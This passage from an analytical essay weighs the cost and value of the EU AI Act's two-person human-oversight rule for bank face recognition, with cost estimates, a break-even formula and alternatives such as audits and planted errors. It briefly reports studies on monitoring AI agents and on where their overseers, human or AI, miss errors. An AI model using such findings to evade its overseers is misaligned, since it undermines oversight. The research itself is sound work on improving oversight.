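The Commission's impact assessment estimated that human oversight would cost deployers, whom the draft Act called "users", €5,000 to €8,000 a year where the use case requires it. The Commission left this cost out of its EU-wide total of €100 million to €500 million for high-risk systems, reasoning that the supplier does not pay it, so that total is not the full cost of the Act. In the supporting study, oversight accounts for €7,764 of the full cost of €29,277 per system, or more than a quarter.

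### The dispute over €30 billion

Critics arrived at a far larger total. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), by the Center for Data Innovation at the American think tank ITIF, estimated more than €30 billion by 2025, a figure that made headlines. It predicted steep costs for developers and users, as well as unquantifiable losses as investors were deterred and entrepreneurs emigrated.

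CEPS objected that the Center had misused its study. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), the Center had probably applied the study's full compliance cost, 17% of the price of an AI system, to all AI investment. The numbers fit this explanation. The highest forecast in the impact assessment adds up to about €182 billion of AI investment in the EU from 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is about €31 billion.

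But the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total. Counting only those systems reduces the cost to about €3 billion over five years. It would fall further because many companies already do some of what the law requires, such as testing their product's accuracy.

CEPS was right about the total, but its reply is less reassuring for small firms. The Center had warned that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS answered that its study had estimated €193,000 to €330,000 to set up a quality management system, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. At the top of that range, the first year would cost €401,400. CEPS argued more convincingly that only providers without such a system pay the full amount, and that they don't pay it again for their next product.

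The official model also treated providers and users alike and assumed that every company only breaks even. The consultancy Intellera questioned these assumptions, and in *The AI Act* (2022) it instead modelled one AI provider with 150 employees and revenue of €23.2 million. This model is more realistic for a supplier of AI tellers, but it doesn't help a bank estimate how much staff time its checks will take.

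All these figures are forecasts. The high-risk duties begin only in December 2027, so nobody can yet compare them with what companies actually spend.

### Figures from the simplification of the Act

The Commission has since acknowledged that several of its 2021 estimates could be too low, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). When it proposed amending the Act in November 2025, it did not carry out a new impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, but it estimated that they could save companies up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs.

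More than half of that, €222.75 million, would come from no longer requiring companies to make sure their staff understand AI. Delaying the high-risk duties would save between €68 million and €204 million, and extending concessions for small firms to somewhat larger ones would save €2.5 million. At the top of the range, these three items make up almost the whole sum, so almost none of the savings would come from cheaper human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) confirms that the proposal would not change the substantive requirements for each level of risk. Article 26 would still require a bank to train its loan overseers, even if the bank no longer had to teach all its staff about AI.

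### Staffing one branch

The cost of the two-person rule in a single branch is easier to estimate. The figures below are illustrative and use Eurostat's average hourly labour cost for 2025, which was €34.9 in the EU and ranged from €12.0 in Bulgaria to €56.8 in Luxembourg, according to The Brussels Times' *EU labour costs climb 4.1% in 2025 amid stark country disparities*. These averages cover the whole economy, and bank staff may well cost more. If each person takes three minutes to check an identification, two people checking it costs €3.49 at the EU average.

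| Daily arrangement | Staff hours | Bulgaria | EU average | Luxembourg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people watch the system for eight hours | 16 | €192.00 | €558.40 | €908.80 |
| Two people check each of five alerts | 0.5 | €6.00 | €17.45 | €28.40 |
| Two people check each of 400 customers | 40 | €480.00 | €1,396.00 | €2,272.00 |

Garicano's opening line suggests two people who watch all day. Checking individual identifications instead costs the same at 160 a day. Checking five alerts a day costs about 3% as much as constant watching, and checking 400 customers a day costs two and a half times as much.

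The cost of oversight depends on how many identifications the bank wants to act on, not how many faces the camera scans. A camera used only to find known fraudsters might scan a thousand people and produce five alerts. If the bank also used it to open every customer's file before they reached the counter, two people would have to confirm each of those identifications too. A bank can therefore avoid most of the cost by not using the camera to identify every customer.

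The time per check matters much less when alerts are rare. Even at ten minutes per check, five alerts would cost only €58 a day, so the bank could afford careful checks. Checking 400 customers for thirty seconds each would cost €233, less than two full-time monitors, but such quick checks would probably miss more errors.

The low figure for five alerts assumes that both people have other work and can interrupt it. If the bank hired someone just to wait for alerts, that person would cost €279 a day, however few alerts there were. Branches can avoid this by sharing the second person, which recital 73 allows. If one fraud office did the second check for 200 branches with five alerts each, it would have 50 hours of work a day, enough for six or seven people. Each branch's share would be under €9 a day.

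Over 250 working days, reviewing five alerts a day would cost about €4,400, slightly less than the Commission's estimate of €5,000 to €8,000 a year for oversight. Checking 400 customers a day would cost €349,000, more than forty times the top of that range.

### Garicano's economic argument

Garicano's complaint about the second human is part of a broader argument that the Act will deprive Europe of most of the benefit of AI. He starts by claiming that the largest gains will come from AI that works unsupervised, such as agents that do the jobs of remote employees. This looks more plausible now than it did in 2024, since several large banks plan to cut thousands of jobs because of AI. But a system can save a lot of work even with some supervision. Commerzbank's Ava, for example, passes only the harder cases to staff.

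The next premise is that the Act burdens exactly these systems. Garicano's rule of thumb, that any AI whose decisions affect someone in the world will be high-risk, is much too broad. The Act lists particular high-risk uses, which the Commission expected to cover only 5% to 15% of AI applications. Ava affects customers when it blocks a card, but that alone does not make it high-risk. Of the seven AI tellers compared earlier, only the one with the ceiling camera clearly needs two people.

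A critic could fairly answer that 5% to 15% of applications might account for a much larger share of the value, since lending, hiring and teaching are all on the list. Compliance also becomes a larger share of the total cost as software gets cheaper to build. In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm describes a tool that sets maths homework to match each pupil's quiz results. Grimm built a version in 20 minutes, but believes that a teacher who used it in class would face the high-risk duties. The Commission had calculated that compliance would add 4% to 5% to the price of a €170,000 system, but it would be almost the entire cost of a tool that takes 20 minutes to build.

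Garicano argues that fixed costs favour large firms, and compares such rules to making every bakery buy a $1 million cookie machine. The estimates for quality management systems support this, since even the lowest, €193,000, is more than the €174,000 in value that an average small or medium-sized enterprise adds each year, according to the impact assessment. The Commission compared that €174,000 only with compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000, which made the burden look light.

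In the Commission's defence, the average small enterprise isn't an AI company, and some costs recur with each new product, so large firms can't spread them as widely as Garicano implies. The Commission also expected small suppliers to gain more from rules that make customers trust AI, because large companies already have a reputation. The evidence from GDPR is mixed. Grimm cites compliance costs of $1.7 million for smaller firms, but in a survey in the impact assessment, only 16% of them had spent more than €50,000 in the first year.

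Whether or not the premise holds for start-ups, it hardly applies to the second human, because staff time is mostly a running cost that grows with use. A small bank pays €17.45 a day for five alerts, and a large one pays €3,490 a day for a thousand. The small bank is at a disadvantage only if it has to keep someone on duty who has nothing else to do.

Garicano concludes that useful services will spread slowly, through large incumbents instead of start-ups. Some evidence supports this. In *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil society organisations, including some in banking. Some firms avoided high-risk products, expected longer development times or faced sceptical investors, while others saw compliance as a competitive advantage. The study drew on 15 interviews and one workshop, so it can show that these reactions exist but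 not how common they are. The German AI Association, which represents the industry, supported the research.

Garicano concedes that innovation will certainly happen anyway because the gains are so large, and that many of the AI firms' complaints concern other EU laws, such as those on data protection. Both points weaken the conclusion. Repealing the Act would not necessarily remove its costs. The Commission thought national governments would probably pass their own laws, and that complying with several of them could cost as much or more.

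The argument also includes the cost of checks but not the cost of mistakes. If a bank freezes an innocent customer's account, employees have to investigate and reverse the decision, and the bank may have to pay compensation or lose the customer. Garicano would rather let free individuals take the gains and losses of new technology. That is reasonable for a customer who chooses an AI teller over a human one, but much less reasonable for a woman whom a ceiling camera mistakes for a fraudster, because she never agreed to the risk.

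### Job cuts and more human checks

By 2026, banks were planning to save money by cutting the kind of staff who would do these checks. Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, according to Insurance Journal. HSBC is considering around 20,000 job cuts, and Nordea plans as many as 1,500. Standard Chartered's chief executive, Bill Winters, spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital" and then had to reassure employees.

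The European Banking Authority is asking national supervisors to make sure people oversee this work properly, including repetitive tasks in middle and back offices. Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA official, wants checks at several points in a process. One of her worries is that AI can wrongly flag honest customers, for example in fraud detection.

Job cuts and human checks are compatible if the checks take much less time than the work AI replaces. A full-time employee in the EU costs about €69,800 a year on average, which would pay for two people to check 20,000 identifications. But a bank that dismisses the people who understand the work may struggle to find good overseers. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, argues that some companies have rehired former senior staff as contractors, often at higher rates, to supervise the software that replaced them. McClune cites a forecast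 by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 companies will rehire 30% of the employees AI replaced.

The cuts may be smaller than announced. Dorrit Brandt, who chairs the Danish finance workers' union, sees no connection between Nordea's plan and what AI can do. Sebastien de Brouwer of the European Banking Federation expects labour shortages and strong unions to push banks towards retraining. He also warns that Europe's tighter oversight could leave its banks with higher costs, but says nobody in Europe wants "no rules at all".

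The EBA's request could easily cost more than the two-person rule, because it covers far more of a bank's work. Suppose a bank handles 400 loan applications a day and one person checks each at four points, for three minutes each time. That would take 80 hours of work a day, or ten full-time employees' work, and cost €2,792. Merkeviciute did not ask for a check on every case, so the bank might need to review only a sample. Even if it checked one application in ten, it would spend €279 a day, sixteen times the cost of having two people confirm five camera alerts.

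## When a second check is worth its cost

At the average EU labour cost, three minutes of a second person's time costs a bank about €1.75. Whether that is worth paying depends on how often the second person prevents a wrong action and how much harm the action would have done.

### The break-even sum

A second check is worth its cost when

e × m × c × H > K

where

- e is the share of the system's results that are wrong
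- m is the share of those wrong results that the first person misses
- c is the share of the missed errors that the second person catches
- H is the average harm, in euros, of acting on a wrong result
- K is the cost of the second check, in euros per result

The value of c has to allow for any loss of independence between the two people, so it will usually be lower than the second person's catch rate when working alone.

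Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of results are wrong, the first person misses 30% of the errors and the second catches half of those. The second person then prevents three wrong actions in every 200 results (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015). At €1.75 per check, the break-even harm is €1.75 ÷ 0.015, or about €117. If only 0.1% of results are wrong and nothing else changes, the second person prevents one wrong action in about 6,700 results, and the break-even harm rises to about €11,700.

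The second person will also reject some correct results, and the bank has to add the cost of those rejections to K. Suppose the first person lets every correct result through, the second wrongly rejects 5% of them, and each rejection costs €10 in delay and extra work. When 10% of results are wrong, this adds about €0.45 per result and raises the break-even harm to €147. When 0.1% are wrong, the break-even harm rises to about €15,000, and the second person blocks roughly 330 correct results for every wrong action they prevent.

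### A balance, a transfer and an accusation

The table applies the sum to three tasks of an AI bank teller, using only illustrative inputs. In all three cases, the first person misses 30% of the errors, and the second catches half of those but wrongly rejects 5% of correct results. A wrong rejection costs €10 in the first two cases and €2,000 in the third, because there it lets a real fraudster go.

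| | Balance enquiry | €50,000 transfer | Suspected fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of results that are wrong | 0.1% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Harm of one wrong action | €5 | €20,000 | €500 |
| Harm prevented per check | €0.00075 | €3.00 | €71.25 |
| Cost per check, with wrong rejections | €2.25 | €2.25 | €6.75 |
| Worth a second check? | No | Yes | Yes |

For the balance enquiry, the second check prevents less than a tenth of a cent of harm. Even the first check isn't worth paying for, since it would prevent only about a third of a cent of harm. The bank should let the AI teller answer without a human check and make it easy for customers to query a figure that looks wrong.

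A second check on the transfer is only just worth its cost. The €20,000 is the bank's average loss after recovering the rest of a misdirected payment. The result depends heavily on the error rate. If the teller got one transfer in 10,000 wrong instead of one in 1,000, a second check would be worth its cost only where the average loss per error exceeded about €150,000. A bank that knows its error rate can use this calculation to set a limit and send only transfers above it to a second person.

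The ceiling camera flagged the suspected fraudster as a match, and in the earlier example it produced about twenty false alerts for every true one. With so many errors to catch, the second check is worth its cost if wrongly turning a customer away does more than about €47 of harm. It would still be worth it if each escaped fraudster cost the bank €20,000. The calculation therefore supports having a second person check the match in the kind of case that worried the EU's lawmakers.

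### What the sum leaves out

The €500 represents the harm to a woman whom staff accuse of fraud in front of other customers. Nobody has measured that harm, and it has no market price. Kaminski and Selbst point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that human rights violations typically can't be quantified, and that EU law is normally concerned with whether someone violated a right, not how much measurable harm resulted. On their view, a bank could not justify accusing innocent people by showing that the number of false accusations was economically efficient.

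This is a serious objection to the calculation, but it doesn't by itself show that two people are needed. No procedure prevents every false accusation, so lawmakers still have to decide how much effort to require. With the inputs above, a third person who caught half of the remaining errors would prevent one more wrong accusation in every 14 alerts. The Act doesn't require a third person, so it too allows some avoidable harm.

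The result also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the bank bears only €20 of the €500, through complaints and lost business. The second check then saves the bank €2.85 and costs it €6.75, so a bank that counted only its own losses would skip the check. Courts could correct this by making banks pay for the harm they cause. But Kaminski and Selbst note that the Act gives individuals few rights, mainly a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and that the Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Customers can still complain or sue under the GDPR and national law, so the bank does face some of the cost.

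An average error rate may also hide the fact that most errors fall on a few groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software that British police use to search custody photographs. At one match threshold, the software produced a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people who were not in the database, compared with 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. At those rates, 10,000 visits to a bank by white customers would cause 4 false alerts, and 10,000 visits by Black women would cause 990. A bank would probably see lower rates because its database would be smaller than the test's, which held about 180,000 photographs, but the imbalance could be similar.

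If the first checker misses 30% of these false alerts, about 300 of the Black women's visits end in a wrong accusation, compared with one of the white customers' visits. A second checker who catches half of the alerts the first one missed would halve both numbers but leave the ratio between them unchanged. Unequal errors are a good reason to limit the bank's freedom to rely on averages, but a law that set standards for the software would address them more directly than a law that required a second checker.

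### A fixed rule or a risk-based one

If a bank may calculate for itself whether a second check is worth the cost, it also chooses the inputs, and it saves money by choosing low ones. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that its oversight was the best possible. If a fixed rule requires two monitors, an inspector can at least check the log for two names. A fixed rule also saves a small bank the expense of measuring its own error rates to find out what the law requires.

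In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) objected that the draft of Article 14(5) gave no reason why two overseers are better than one for biometrics in particular. Laux thought the provision might be meant to guard against a single overseer with bad motives. If lawmakers wanted better judgement, Laux argued, they should have added a third person, since two are almost always too few to gain anything by pooling their opinions.

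Recital 73 now names the consequences of a false match, which partly answers the first objection, but it doesn't explain why a second person is the best remedy. The objection about numbers applies to a group that decides by majority, but under the two-person rule one refusal blocks a match. In the face-matching data described earlier, this would stop most false matches if the two people judged independently, so two are enough if the only aim is to avoid false matches.

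The better criticism is that Article 14(5) applies according to the technology used, regardless of what the bank does with the result. Two people must confirm a ceiling camera's identification of a regular customer before the bank may greet them by name, even though a mistake would cause only brief embarrassment, but the rule doesn't cover an AI teller that sends €50,000 to the wrong account.

A risk-based rule would instead set the level of human oversight according to the risk of harm. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose that an organisation first assess the risk of each use. People would take part in decisions where their judgement can prevent harm in real time, and would only monitor the system where occasional intervention is enough, as in financial fraud detection. They concede that human review can cause delays in urgent cases. They apply this classification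 to examples such as bank loans, but don't show that organisations which follow it make fewer mistakes.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) contains a risk-based version of the two-person rule. It calls for more than one person to independently oversee any decision that has legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, such as a disciplinary proceeding or a withdrawal of funds. It also calls for a documented way to break a tie, which the Act lacks. The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment for EU institutions, so no bank has to follow it.

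The EU's scientific and ethics advisers took a similar position in a joint statement of 16 November 2026. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* recommends that lower-risk uses of AI move faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses get stronger testing and human oversight. It also warns against weakening existing legislation, so it can't be read as opposing Article 14.

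It would probably be better to still require two people to confirm an AI system's identification, but only before a bank refuses to serve someone, freezes an account or calls the police. Ordinary oversight would cover everything else. An inspector could check this almost as easily as the present rule. The bank could greet its 400 customers a day without 800 checks, and the woman whom the camera mistakes for Jana Kos would still be protected. Lawyers would argue about borderline cases, such as a guard who only asks a customer to wait.

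### Making fewer errors in the first place

A second check is most worthwhile when the system makes many errors, which is a reason to look at the system first. If 10% of results are wrong and one person misses 30% of the errors, three results in 100 lead to a wrong action. A second person who catches half of those reduces that to 1.5. Halving the system's error rate has the same effect without adding labour cost to each result. The EDPS advises that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into service until it is fixed.

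The simplest way to improve face recognition is to use a stricter match threshold. When the National Physical Laboratory raised the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, the software made no false matches in 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the database. But it found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database, compared with 99.9% with no threshold.

Even with no errors in 3,914 searches, the true error rate could be as high as one in 1,300 with 95% confidence, by a standard approximation (three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, a branch with 1,000 visitors a day would have a false alert on most days. The uncertainty is greater than that, because the test used the same 401 people repeatedly. The photographs were also mostly sharp and well framed, unlike stills from a ceiling camera.

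British police found the loss of matches harder to accept than the laboratory figures suggest. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs ordered a stricter threshold after learning in September 2024 that the software was biased. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the order the following month. Some of the lost matches must have been false, but the documents don't show how many. A bank under pressure to catch fraudsters could loosen its threshold just as quickly without its customers knowing.

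A bank can also shorten its list of fraudsters to reduce false alerts. According to laboratory figures reported by Computer Weekly, a system that scans live crowds, at its recommended setting, falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 faces and one in 60,000 against a list of 1,000. At those rates, a branch with 1,000 visitors a day would get a false alert every six days with the longer list and every two months with the shorter one. However, people removed from the list could then walk in unnoticed.

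With better software, a bank may not have to choose between false matches and missed ones. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the algorithm the Home Office plans to use in its new national service identified everyone correctly and made no false matches in any group, over a range of thresholds. If it did nearly as well with a bank's camera, two people checking its results would have very few errors to catch.

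### Checking only the doubtful cases

The bank could also reserve the second person for results that are likely to be wrong or would do great harm. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for deciding which machine-read documents a person should review. In the notation used here, review pays when

q < 1 − r − K/H

where q is the probability that the machine's result is right and r is the probability that the result is still wrong after review. Suppose review costs €1.75 and leaves 2% of results wrong. With €1,000 at stake, a person should review any result that is less than 97.8% certain. With €20 at stake, the limit drops to about 89%.

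The rule works only if the machine's stated certainty is accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on regulated firms, advises buyers to ask vendors whether a system can detect its own errors, because that affects the cost of checking more than accuracy does.

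A second system can also point the reviewer to a specific possible error. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated second checks on applications for American food aid before the state pays out. In one version, a statistical model ranked cases by risk and the reviewer searched the riskiest for mistakes. In another, an AI system also flagged particular discrepancies, such as a wage that didn't match the payslip. Review based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that used both risk scores and flags.

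Much of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while checking a whole category, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. The advantage persisted when these figures changed, but nobody has yet shown that AI flags work this well on real cases. Flags also can't reveal what is missing from the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned, and the same would be true of an AI teller's loan files.

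### Audits and planted errors

In a random audit, someone re-examines a sample of decisions after the fact. The EDPS checklist gives 10% as an example sampling rate and calls for a mix of outcomes, so that auditors see approvals as well as refusals. For a loan teller that decides 400 applications a day, a 10% sample would cost about €70 a day at three minutes each, compared with €700 for a second check of everything. But if 0.1% of the decisions were wrong, the auditor would find only about one of the ten errors the teller made every 25 working days.

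Audits influence behaviour more when money depends on them. Chohlas-Wood describes how auditors in each American state re-examine a random sample of food-aid cases, re-interview the households and collect new information. From October 2027, a state where payment errors reach 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits itself. That gives states a strong reason to prevent errors, but some have considered restricting who can get aid, or leaving the programme, to avoid the charge. A bank that faced fines for wrongly approved loans might similarly refuse more applicants.

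DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that an overseer who almost never overrules a system may have an excellent system or may not be looking. Planted errors distinguish the two cases by testing the overseers directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends tracking how many planted errors people catch, and comparing how often they overrule the system with its measured error rate.

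People's accounts of their own care are a poor substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers planted defects in an AI agent's work and separately recorded how thorough participants thought they had been, what they did to check, and whether they dealt with the defect. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises what appears to be the same experiment, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that gave no outward sign, because their general checks couldn't expose them.

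Testing a clerk with planted false matches takes a long time where alerts are rare. If the clerk catches 40 of 50, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, and at one planted match per working day the bank would need ten weeks to get even that estimate. The bank must also make sure that a planted match can never trigger action against a real customer. If the clerk learns to recognise the planted matches, the test will overstate their catch rate.

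### A second algorithm

A bank could have a different supplier's software compare the same two faces and alert staff only when both systems agree that they match. This costs almost nothing per match and takes no noticeable time. It helps only to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes. The bank would have to test this, since the suppliers may have trained their software on similar photographs. Under Article 14(5) the second system can't replace either person, but it can reduce the number of alerts they have to check.

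There is some evidence on AI systems that check other AI systems, though not on checking faces. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI supervisors that watched AI agents and could intervene. The best two prevented far more damage than they caused, and the other three did noticeably worse. One of the five raised false alarms in 8 of the 25 runs where the agent was succeeding, so a bank would have to test the supervisor as well as the AI teller.

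*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer almost always checked either everything in a draft or nothing, even though a partial check can save time. The reviewer could check up to nine lines, at three minutes each, and an error it missed would waste ten hours. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600). The reviewer sensibly switched from checking nothing to checking everything at about that point. But a single lookup caught 32% of the errors in the test drafts. At an error rate of 4%, the average time lost per draft would be 24 minutes with no check, 27 with a full check and about 19 with a single lookup. A bank that can't justify a full second check may still benefit from a short one aimed at the most likely fault, whether software or a person does it.

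### Quick appeals

Appeals reduce the harm from each error, not the number of errors. Suppose a wrongly frozen account does €500 of harm if it stays frozen for a week and €20 if the customer can get it unfrozen within an hour. With the first set of inputs, where the second person prevents 0.015 wrong actions per result, a second check prevents €7.50 of harm per result if accounts stay frozen for a week and €0.30 if they are unfrozen within an hour. A bank with a fast appeals desk could drop the check and spend staff time only on customers who complain. DLA Piper suggests treating repeated successful appeals as a sign that the system itself needs correcting.

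An appeal works where harm builds up over time, but it can't undo an arrest or a public accusation. It also doesn't help customers who don't know that anything happened, like the shoppers in New Zealand whom staff may have wrongly watched from a distance. And it puts the work of correcting the bank's mistake on the person harmed by it.

### Testing whether oversight works

These comparisons mean little unless the bank knows how well its own people perform. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two extremes for assessing oversight. One is a checklist, with which an auditor confirms, for example, that the overseer has had training on automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but a bank could meet every requirement with overseers who catch no errors. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice and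 correct wrong outputs. Researchers can also compare screens or working conditions to see which help most.

These tests need people trained in experimental psychology or a similar field, and the results may not carry over from one bank to another. It is unclear how often a bank should repeat a test after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the answers leave doubt. When there is no agreed right answer, as with fairness in lending, even an experiment can't show whether the overseers did well.

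The right answer is known for face matches, so the objections to testing are mostly about cost. Lonkar proposes recording four outcomes: errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, correct results the reviewer changed, and doubtful cases the reviewer passed on to someone else. With two people, those records would supply most of the inputs to the break-even calculation. The hardest input to estimate is c, the share of the first person's misses that the second person catches, because only those misses count towards it. If 100 planted false matches leave 30 for the second person, who catches 15, the true share could be between about a third and two-thirds. Several banks that use the same product could pool their results, or the provider could run one large test for all of them.

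Researchers called for the Act to require such tests while it was still a draft, The Parliament Magazine reported. Laux thought in 2023 that the draft could not be read as requiring them, but wanted technical standards to make companies disclose how their overseers perform. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which Laux and Langer wrote with others, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and still lists how to evaluate oversight among the unsolved problems.

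### Planning for overseers who fail

In a wider proposal, Laux expects some overseers to lack the skill for the job and others to have the wrong incentives. Laux borrows from a theory of democracy associated with the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, which holds that people can reasonably trust a government because elections, courts and divided powers are designed with the expectation that officials may let them down. Laux calls this institutionalised distrust and wants to build it into the oversight of AI.

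The proposal separates people who influence a decision before the system's output becomes final from people who can only correct it afterwards. At the bank, the clerk and the fraud officer belong to the first group, and auditors and appeals staff to the second. Laux then sets out six principles for organising their work:

- Justification: the organisation gives reasons for using the system, and evidence that its overseers are competent.
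- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they don't grow too close to the company that pays them.
- Collective decisions: several people decide, so that one careless or corrupt person can't do so alone.
- Limited competence: no single oversight body gains unchecked power, and rival bodies can keep an eye on each other.
- Justiciability and accountability: the people affected can appeal or go to court.
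- Transparency: the organisation publishes how oversight works and how well the overseers did in tests.

The two-person rule covers only the third of these. A bank that followed the rest would have to show that its clerk and fraud officer can tell faces apart, let an outsider audit their record, and give the woman at the door a way to challenge them. The EDPS checklist adds protections for the overseers, including a maximum workload per shift, the right to stop the system without reprisal, and an inquiry into causes after a failure instead of a search for someone to blame.

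Laux admits that the principles can conflict. An auditor who changes every year is harder for the bank to influence but has less time to learn how its system works, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum level of expertise. Groups can also amplify their members' errors. Laux expects the principles to help more reliably with bad incentives than with lack of skill. They may therefore help less with the ceiling camera, where the main difficulty is that most people are poor at comparing strangers' faces.

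Laux wrote mainly with public authorities in mind and did not test the proposal. A bank has less reason than a government to publish how often its staff accuse the wrong person, and would probably do so only if a regulator or a technical standard required it.
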